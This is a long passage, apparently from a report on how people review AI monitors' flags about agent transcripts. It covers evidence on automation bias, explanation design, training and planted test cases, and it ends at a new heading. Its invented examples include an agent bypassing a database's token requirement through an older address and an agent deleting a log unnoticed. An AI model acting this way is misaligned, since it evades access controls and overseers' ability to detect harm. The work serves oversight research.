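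Explanations of the AI's answers made no reliable difference to people's overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT, people accepted more of the AI's answers when they saw explanations, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there themselves.

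Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not make them more accurate.

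Cohen and colleagues found the opposite on LSAT questions. Eighty other students, in groups of 20, each answered ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly. Those who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also saw an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5%, higher than the AI's own 60%. On the questions the AI got wrong, the explanation raised the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 47.5%. Explanations written by experts, taken from the earlier study, helped much less, and students who saw them scored 55.5% overall.

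Judging a transcript is more like answering an LSAT question than solving a visual puzzle, so this result is encouraging for explanations. But the groups were small, and the tasks differed in model and explanation quality as well as in the kind of reasoning. Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Google DeepMind warns in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of having a person check.

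### Explanations that are cheap to check

In a study by Bansal and colleagues, only 2% of the people who answered LSAT questions reported using the explanation to check the AI's reasoning. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many will accept the answer without checking it.

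They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the true exit of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not reliably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, the drawn route clearly reduced these mistakes. A written list of directions ("left, up, right...") contained the same information but worked no better than showing the exit alone. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the theory predicts.

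When the AI was wrong, the route it drew always passed through a wall. In one version, the route turned blue where it crossed the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong exit. A monitor's explanation rarely contains such clear proof of its own error, but a team can make many of the explanation's claims easier to check by linking each one to the relevant line of the transcript.

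Links to evidence work better for some claims than for others. A reviewer can check "the employee allowed this at step 3" in seconds, but can check "nobody allowed this" only by reading everything the employee wrote. An action is usually a breach because nobody allowed it, so a link to the suspicious command is not enough.

### Verdicts with a confidence figure

A confidence figure should help a reviewer decide when to follow the monitor and when to look harder. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made a prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Half were told how many times out of ten the AI was right in similar cases.

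People who saw this figure appropriately switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final predictions were no more accurate. Cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people, so those who rightly hesitated to follow it had nothing better to rely on. A second experiment replaced the figure with a chart of the factors behind each prediction and found no benefit, but it had only nine participants. A confidence figure is therefore most useful to a reviewer who can get information that the monitor lacks, for example by asking the employee.

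The probability shown to the reviewer must also be calibrated. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw these probabilities scored 47.0%, no better than those who saw the answer alone.

Even a well-calibrated probability can mislead a reviewer. Some participants in Bansal and colleagues' study said they trusted the AI only when its confidence was above a threshold, usually between 80% and 100%. In the worked example, each filtered flag has a 13% chance of being correct, which is above the 2% cutoff for escalating, but a reviewer with the same habit would dismiss them all. If the screen shows a probability, it should show the cutoff beside it.

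### Quoted evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared the options in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study of amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are. Participants judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

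The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people working without help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The confidence score was useful even though nobody saw it, because it identified the cases where human judgement improved accuracy.

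The researchers then tested nine kinds of help against no help, with an average of 72 people in each group. The table shows results on the 280 difficult sentences for six of the ten conditions.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone | Better than no help | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |
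| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse than no help |
| Two opposing arguments | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and a verdict helped more when the AI was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong. The opposing arguments may have failed partly because they were twice as long as any other display and people ignored them. In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, combining the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of people who had seen the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

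In a later round, people from the same pool had become much better at the task with practice, and unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time. Quoted evidence no longer helped them, and the display that showed everything made them less accurate than having no help. Reviewers at AI developers are often researchers who do this work every week, so they probably resemble the practised group more than the beginners. For them, the study is a better reason to withhold the verdict than to expect much from the quotations.

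It is also harder to hide a verdict in a review queue. If the queue contains only flagged cases, reviewers know the monitor's verdict before they start reading. A team can weaken this cue by mixing in, unmarked, the dropped flags and unflagged transcripts it already sets time aside to read. Reviewers still need to know how often flags are correct before they decide whether to escalate, so the screen should show where the case came from once they have recorded their findings.

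### One flagged transcript shown in two ways

In the invented case of the agent that used an older address to get round a database's token requirement, suppose the employee had written early on, "If a database gives you trouble, use last year's address." The monitor missed this message and flagged the download.

The first screen gives a verdict and an explanation: "Unsafe. The agent bypassed the token requirement to obtain data. It had no token and no permission, and it expected the older address to skip the check." The second screen shows everything the employee wrote, then the server's refusal at step 38, the agent's command at step 40 and the result at step 41, with no verdict. Each item links to its place in the transcript.

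| What the reviewer needs to know | Explained verdict | Quoted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Did the database refuse access? | The monitor asserts it | The server's reply shows it |
| Did the agent get round the refusal? | The monitor asserts it | The command and its result show it |
| Had the employee allowed this? | The monitor says no, with nothing to check | The reviewer can read the message and judge what it permits |
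| Did the agent do anything else unsafe? | Unknown | Unknown |

The employee's message does not settle the matter, because "trouble" may have meant a slow server rather than a refusal, and the employee may not have had the authority to waive the requirement. But a reviewer who sees the second screen knows there is a question to ask, while a reviewer who sees the first would have to open the transcript and look for a reason to doubt a confident, coherent account.

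The second screen works here only because it shows all of the employee's messages. If the monitor had selected which ones to quote, it would probably have left out the message it missed. Agents can work for hours on a few instructions, so a complete list of the employee's messages is often short enough to read. The team should also quote a few lines on either side of each passage, because context can change a sentence's meaning.

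Neither screen would show anything the monitor did not detect, such as the deleted log in the earlier example, so the second screen should show how much of the transcript its quotations leave out.

The agent's own reasoning is useful evidence, but it comes from the system under review, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. A screen should label the agent's justification as the agent's account and show it separately from records the agent did not write, such as the employee's messages and the server's replies. If the agent says it had permission, the reviewer should look for that permission in those records.

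### Judging before the verdict appears

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested both and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of its uncertainty. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

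| Choosing which ingredient to remove | Suggestion shown immediately | Decide first, wait or click | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but they still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that they also rejected some good suggestions. Accuracy when the AI was correct seems to have fallen from about 72% to 67%, based on the averages in the table. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting or clicking.

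People found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to give lower trust and preference ratings when they did better on the AI's mistakes, although average preference did not differ reliably between the two kinds of design (3.62 and 3.78 out of 5). A team should therefore not choose a review screen by asking reviewers which one they like. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't, so reviewers on the same team may benefit unequally.

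A recorded first answer can also make people stubborn. When the students solving Cohen and colleagues' puzzles disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating, but only 36% of the time if they had given it the highest. Confident students were less willing to switch whether or not the AI was right. A form that asks the reviewer to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" encourages the reviewer to commit to an answer in the same way. A better form would ask what the agent did, which step shows it and who had allowed it, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer to each.

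### Research that starts from the AI's answer

A first judgement offers little protection if the person has nothing to base it on. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied scalable oversight, the more common name for amplified oversight, in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model they knew was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate.

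On average, doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Half of the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up, but these did not help: they were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer without any research.

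Participants often became more confident when they found nothing that contradicted the AI. One explained, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A fruitless search can justify a small increase in confidence if it had a fair chance of finding a contradiction. But people who judged their searches correctly would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers, because the occasional contradiction would lower their confidence by more than the many fruitless searches raised it. The results therefore suggest that participants gave their fruitless searches too much weight.

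Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The experiment shows that 20 minutes of honest effort can leave a non-expert more attached to a wrong answer. However, it had no group that researched the questions without seeing the AI's answer, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from that answer and how much from the difficulty of the questions.

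A reviewer who reads the monitor's claim that "the employee authorised this" and then searches the transcript may find nothing against it. The reviewer should then ask whether the search could have found such evidence, since a search of one conversation cannot rule out that the employee withdrew permission in another. Reading the employee's messages and the main actions before the monitor's conclusion is safer, because the reviewer then bases a first judgement on the evidence and does not search the transcript to defend an answer already given.

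### Where deciding first is worth the time

Bansal and colleagues note that withholding the AI's answer until people have solved the task may remove any gain in speed. The same objection applies to monitoring, because developers use summaries and automated investigations to reduce reading. If the reviewer would read the transcript anyway, recording a judgement first adds perhaps half a minute. The delay is much longer when a reviewer who could have checked a summary in three minutes has to read the transcript for ten.

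A rough calculation shows where those seven minutes are well spent. As before, it takes C as the loss from a needless escalation and assumes that a miss is 50 times as bad and ten minutes of reading a tenth as bad. It also assumes, from the meal experiment, that deciding first leads reviewers to correct 19 more of every 100 wrong verdicts but also to reject 5 more of every 100 right ones. The first column covers cases that automated investigations have cleared, and the second covers the filtered flags from the worked example.

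| Effect of deciding first | 100 all-clears, 5 of them wrong | 57 filtered flags, 7.2 of them correct |
|---|---|---|
| More wrong verdicts rejected | 0.95 misses avoided, saving 47.5C | 9.5 needless escalations avoided, saving 9.5C |
| More right verdicts rejected | 4.75 needless escalations, costing 4.75C | 0.36 misses, costing 18C |
| Extra reading time | 7C | 4C |
| Total | Saves about 36C | Loses about 13C |

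Deciding first is worthwhile for all-clears because it makes reviewers more willing to disagree, and disagreeing with an all-clear keeps a case open. For flags, that willingness leads them to close a few sound cases, which does more harm than the needless escalations it prevents would. The figures for meals will not carry over exactly, and the 5 is only inferred from rounded averages. But under these assumptions, deciding first would be worthwhile whenever more than about 1.3% of all-clears were wrong.

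A team could therefore require reviewers to make their own judgement before seeing the monitor's whenever the monitor proposes to close a case or rates it as minor, starting with agents that could do serious damage. For flags, the team could show the quoted evidence first and reveal the verdict on request, but tell reviewers to apply the escalation cutoff when a case is inconclusive. It can skip the initial judgement when one quoted line settles the case. If an agent may still be causing harm, the reviewer should stop it first and then judge the case carefully.

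The team can test this policy by showing the verdict first for a random half of its all-clears and the evidence first for the other half. Detecting a difference as large as the one in the meal experiment (8% against 27%) would take about 60 wrong all-clears in each half. If 5% of all-clears are wrong, reviewers would have to judge about 2,400 all-clears, and somebody would have to establish which were wrong. Most teams would get an answer sooner by using cases whose correct verdict they already know.

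## Preparing reviewers through training, accountability and practice

Reviewers can skip the evidence on even a well-designed screen. Skitka's flight simulation suggests that warning them that the monitor makes mistakes does little by itself. Letting trainees experience the mistakes changes their behaviour more, although they seem to learn something different from each kind of mistake.

### Experiencing a silent failure or a wrong diagnosis

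*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check all of this against the system's own readings, and they had spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand.

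The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure they noticed. For the rest, it caught all ten. In the test, the aid missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| Behaviour in the test | Warning only | Warning and silent failures |
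|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had experienced silent failures looked at the system more often when nothing seemed wrong, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees who had received wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. The researchers thought such training would reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

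Wrong diagnoses and silent failures teach different lessons because they require trainees to do different things. After a wrong diagnosis, people learn to check a claim against the evidence, and each new diagnosis prompts them to do so. Silent failures teach them to search for problems without a prompt. A reviewer who trains only on false flags may therefore get better at rejecting false accusations but still never read past the step that the monitor marked.

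People can also miss an error after opening the evidence. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Trainers should therefore ask trainees what in the transcript supports or contradicts the monitor's output, not just whether they opened the transcript.

Students who had received only a warning did much better on the second missed fault, so they seem to have learned nearly as much from a single live failure as the others learned from training. Reviewers of AI agents can't count on learning this way, because a harmful transcript that nobody opened may never come to light, whereas a broken life-support system eventually becomes obvious.

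The experiment analysed only 23 students, so the 18% in the table represents two people. The test also took place on the same day as the training, and the effect may fade over weeks.

### Explaining the errors and telling people to check

Skitka's experiment with pairs also compared three briefings. One group of students was told that they could verify the aid's output, and a second that they must. A third was told that they must, and was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, respectively.

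Only the explanation of the errors made a reliable difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect. The explanation may have worked because it told students what could go wrong, whereas an order to verify leaves people to decide how much to check. The explanation did not help students notice events that the aid failed to announce.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That fits these results if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the best-instructed students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Explaining the errors is worth the few minutes it takes, but a team should not treat it as a safeguard.

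### Accountability for accuracy

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to answer for their decisions. In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for something else, such as fast responses, did not have this benefit.

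*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* also found that accountability helped. Fifty-two students identified targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, but not when they were accountable for their performance.

Professional pilots responded less to accountability. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were in simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable, which could explain the result.

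Praising reviewers for clearing the queue quickly makes them accountable for speed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. At an AI developer, a researcher whose experiment would stop if a flag proved correct should not be the one to dismiss that flag.

To hold reviewers accountable for accuracy, a team also needs to know which decisions were accurate, and it can't learn that from the reviewers' own records. Until it has independent checks, the team can ask reviewers to defend a few decisions each week by pointing to the steps in the transcript that justified them.

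### Two reviewers on a serious flag

Adding a second reviewer for serious flags may not reduce errors. In Skitka's study, pairs made as many errors as people working alone, perhaps because people often put in less effort when they share responsibility. However, the co-pilots in these pairs also had up to 75 multiplication problems to do, and only the pilot could respond to events. In a series of experiments on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues also found no benefit from having two people search together.

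These experiments are a good reason not to have two people review cases at the same screen, but they did not test people who read a case separately and record their verdicts before talking. In breast cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which each case gets a second reading.

Whether a second reading helps depends on how often the reviewers make the same errors and on what the team does when they disagree. Suppose each reviewer misses 16% of harmful cases, as in the earlier illustration. In the last column of the table, half of those misses are cases too hard for any reviewer, and the rest are independent from one reviewer to the next.

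| Rule | Misses if errors are unrelated | Misses if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 16% | 16% |
| Escalate if either reviewer would | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| Escalate only if both would | 29% | 23% |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before escalating a flag leads to more misses than using one reviewer. For serious flags, where a miss is far worse than a needless escalation, either reviewer should be able to escalate alone. If the second reviewer reads the first one's conclusion and just agrees with it, misses stay at 16%.

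Having two people read every case would double the work. The team can instead give a second reviewer only the serious flags that the first reviewer wants to dismiss, since colleagues will look at the escalated ones anyway. The team can also mix in a few escalated cases so that the second reviewer can't infer the first verdict from being given a case. The second reviewer should start from the transcript, without seeing the first verdict or the monitor's summary.

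### Practice with frequent harmful cases

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased the detection of rare targets. In that method, people searched for long stretches with few targets and no feedback, interrupted by short bursts in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether they were right. The benefit carried over to the stretches with rare targets, but false alarms also rose.

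This pattern makes sense if, as Caruso and colleagues found, rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. Feedback during a burst should teach people that targets are common, and without feedback afterwards they have less chance to learn that targets have become rare again. Live review of AI agents already lacks regular feedback, so a team would only need to add the bursts.

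The extra false alarms matter little in a queue of filtered flags. If practice raises a reviewer's detection of harmful cases from 84% to 90%, it avoids 0.43 misses among the 57 filtered flags in the worked example. When a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, that is worth about 22 needless escalations. Practice would therefore do more harm than good only if it raised the share of harmless cases wrongly escalated by more than 43 percentage points. For randomly chosen transcripts, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, an increase of 0.03 percentage points would cancel the benefit.

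Full transcripts are too long for a short burst of practice. A team could instead use 20 extracts that take about a minute each, half of them harmful, and tell the reviewer after each one whether it was harmful. Nobody has shown that this works for transcripts, and it can't teach a reviewer to recognise a kind of misbehaviour they have never seen.

### Whether skill wears away

Reviewers who read transcripts well may lose the skill if the monitor does most of the reading. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial control. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but automation has left them with less practice.

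The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps, using it on some days and not on others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

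The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall in detection. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that differences between the patients in the two periods may remain after statistical adjustment. The study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument.

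One of the study's results fits these objections. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, no better than the 28.4% before they had the AI. A loss of unaided skill would mainly affect examinations without AI, whereas heavier workloads or different patients could lower detection with or without it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The share of examinations in which experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres went from 28.3% before the period to 27.2% after it, while the share for inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment, though some inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the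 final period. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a three-year study at one centre that found no decline either, although the study team included developers of the AI.

When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. If so, it could be more a lapse in attention than a loss of knowledge. Reviewers of AI agents are more like the Polish doctors, because they may read an unflagged transcript in the same week as dozens of flagged ones.

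In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues argued more broadly that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who delegate work to agents look for evidence and consider alternatives less often, so they get worse at both, and beginners may never learn. The decline could also reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agents will produce more such summaries. A monitor retrained on its reviewers' verdicts could go wrong in a similar way.

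One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. Their argument is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Mitchell and colleagues also focus mainly on people who supervise an agent while using it for their own work, whereas a dedicated reviewer who reads transcripts, and not only summaries, keeps practising the skill. Even so, the regular unaided practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend takes little enough effort to adopt as a precaution.

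### A training sequence for a new reviewer

No experiment has tested a full training course for people who review flags about AI agents. The table adds a measure from airport security to those above. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* trained novices to recognise permitted items so they could rule these out and notice what was left. The equivalent for a reviewer is learning what ordinary agent behaviour looks like.

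| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Read harmless transcripts until routine agent behaviour is familiar | Experiment on baggage screening |
| 2. Judge a mixed set of transcripts without the monitor, then see the answers | Inference |
| 3. Learn what omission and commission errors are, with examples | Experiment on students; reduced commission errors only |
| 4. Use the monitor on cases where it raises a false flag, wrongly clears an agent or misses harm | Experiments on wrong diagnoses and silent failures; inference for transcripts |
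| 5. Learn how often each kind of failure happens in live work | Inference, with some support from experiments on alarms |
| 6. Defend several decisions to a colleague who judges accuracy, not speed | Experiments with mixed results |
| 7. Begin live sessions with a short burst of frequent harmful cases | Experiment on visual search; inference for transcripts |
| 8. Judge a few old cases without the monitor every month | Inference |

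Step 4 needs the most preparation. A trainer might use a transcript in which the monitor flagged an authorised download at step 40 but missed a deleted log at step 212. The trainee records a verdict on the whole transcript before the trainer points out the monitor's two mistakes. A separate exercise should include harmful transcripts with no flags, so that the trainee learns to look for harm without being prompted.

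These exercises have to make failures common so that trainees experience them, which is why step 5 follows. If 5 of 20 unflagged transcripts in training are harmful, a trainee could conclude that the lack of a flag is worthless as evidence, when in the worked example only about 1 in 99,000 unflagged transcripts is harmful. Too many staged false flags could similarly teach reviewers to dismiss correct ones.

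When the team replaces the monitor, even experienced reviewers should repeat step 4 with the new monitor's mistakes. Practice with the old monitor's false flags may not prepare them for the kinds of harm the new one misses.

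## Testing reviewers with planted cases and random audits

A team needs cases with known answers to find out whether training has improved reviewers' reliance on the monitor. It can add such cases to the review queue (planted cases) or have independent people read a random sample of real transcripts.

### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, judge the same 80 planted transcripts, all flagged by the monitor, 40 correctly and 40 wrongly. They read each transcript, record a first judgement, see the monitor's verdict, and then make a final decision. The test also includes unflagged transcripts, which the table leaves out, so that the reviewers can't guess the verdict. Each reviewer first judges 12 of the harmful transcripts and 30 of the harmless ones to be harmless.

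| Invented results | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the monitor in the end | 56 of 80 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Switched to the monitor's verdict after first disagreeing | 18 of 42 (43%) | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| True flags escalated | 34 of 40 (85%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| False flags dismissed | 18 of 40 (45%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Switched to the right verdict after a wrong first judgement | 6 of 12 (50%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
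| Kept a right first judgement against a wrong verdict | 18 of 30 (60%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |

Ana and Ben agree with the monitor and override it equally often, and they might even spend the same time on each case. But Ben makes eight fewer mistakes because he changes his mind in the right cases more often.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the measures in the top two rows the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed experiments on the subject, excluding those that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. The remaining 22 studies still differed in what they measured.

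The ratios in the bottom two rows come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice

relative self-reliance = right judgements kept / cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice

Both ratios leave out cases in which the first judgement matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. For example, a reviewer who can recognise every harmful transcript unaided will escalate all the true flags without relying on the monitor.

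Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in a study of 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, people switched from a wrong answer to right advice only 30% of the time, and kept a right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised the first figure to 39% and left the second about the same. The explanations therefore reduced underreliance without clearly increasing overreliance.

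Calculating the ratios requires reviewers to make a first judgement, which can make them more stubborn. A team could therefore measure the ratios in occasional tests, and track the share of true flags that reviewers escalate and the share of false flags they dismiss in the live queue.

### Comparing reviewers with an ideal decision-maker

A reviewer who escalates a false flag has not necessarily relied on the monitor too much, because reviewers should escalate most inconclusive cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's first judgement and the AI's verdict.

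Suppose a reviewer first judges 40 flagged transcripts to be harmless, but 2 of them are harmful. An employee clearly permitted the action in 20 of the 40, and both harmful cases are among the other 20. As before, a needless escalation costs C and a miss costs 50C.

| Decision on the 40 cases | Needless escalations | Misses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss all (always keep the first judgement) | 0 | 2 | 100C |
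| Escalate all (always follow the monitor) | 38 | 0 | 38C |
| Ideal: escalate the 20 without clear permission | 18 | 0 | 18C |
| Carla: escalates 20 at random | 19 | 1 | 69C |
| Dev: escalates 10 of the 20 without clear permission | 9 | 1 | 59C |

Always following the monitor is the better of the two fixed policies, so its loss of 38C is the baseline. Combining the reviewer's reading with the monitor's verdict can reduce that loss by at most 20C.

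Carla follows the monitor in half of the disagreements, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues would call her extra 51C a discrimination loss. Dev looks for the right evidence but escalates too rarely. Even an ideal decision-maker limited to ten escalations would lose 59C, so Dev's extra 41C is a reliance loss. Reminding Dev of the cutoff should help him, whereas Carla needs clearer evidence or more practice in reading it. Both would do better if they escalated every flag without reading it.

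The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help people with LSAT questions because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the reduction came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

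The ideal is harder to calculate for transcripts than in this example, because every transcript is different. Treating each one as unique overstates how well the ideal decision-maker could do, since it amounts to knowing every answer in advance. Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases. A team could sort its planted cases into "clear permission", "ambiguous permission" and "no permission", then count the harmful ones in each group.

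### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used planted cases to measure screeners' performance for decades. Threat image projection is the software that added pictures of prohibited items to bags in the test of session lengths. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was projected. In the European Union, screeners who detect too few projected threats must take extra training.

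Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), covering 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The airport projected threats onto 2.9% of images. Each screener needed about 100 projected threats for scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues consider that enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. The number needed for 0.7 rose to 189 as average detection approached and passed 90%, because scores bunched near the top.

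The scores also predicted performance against real objects. The airport sent people through security with prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 50% better odds of finding a real one. But screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real threats.

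An AI developer can use the same method but probably can't score each reviewer individually. If a team reads 50 trajectories a week, planting cases at the airport's rate would give the whole team only one or two a week, and reaching 100 would take more than a year. The developer should therefore usually measure the team's performance rather than rank individual reviewers.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of test items that resemble the threats screeners need to find. Some systems for checked baggage show a complete prepared image of a bag instead of adding a threat to the image of a passenger's bag. Staff can then remove unrealistic images in advance and include harmless bags to measure false alarms. Complete planted transcripts have the same two advantages over harmful commands pasted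 into real sessions.

### Reliance drills

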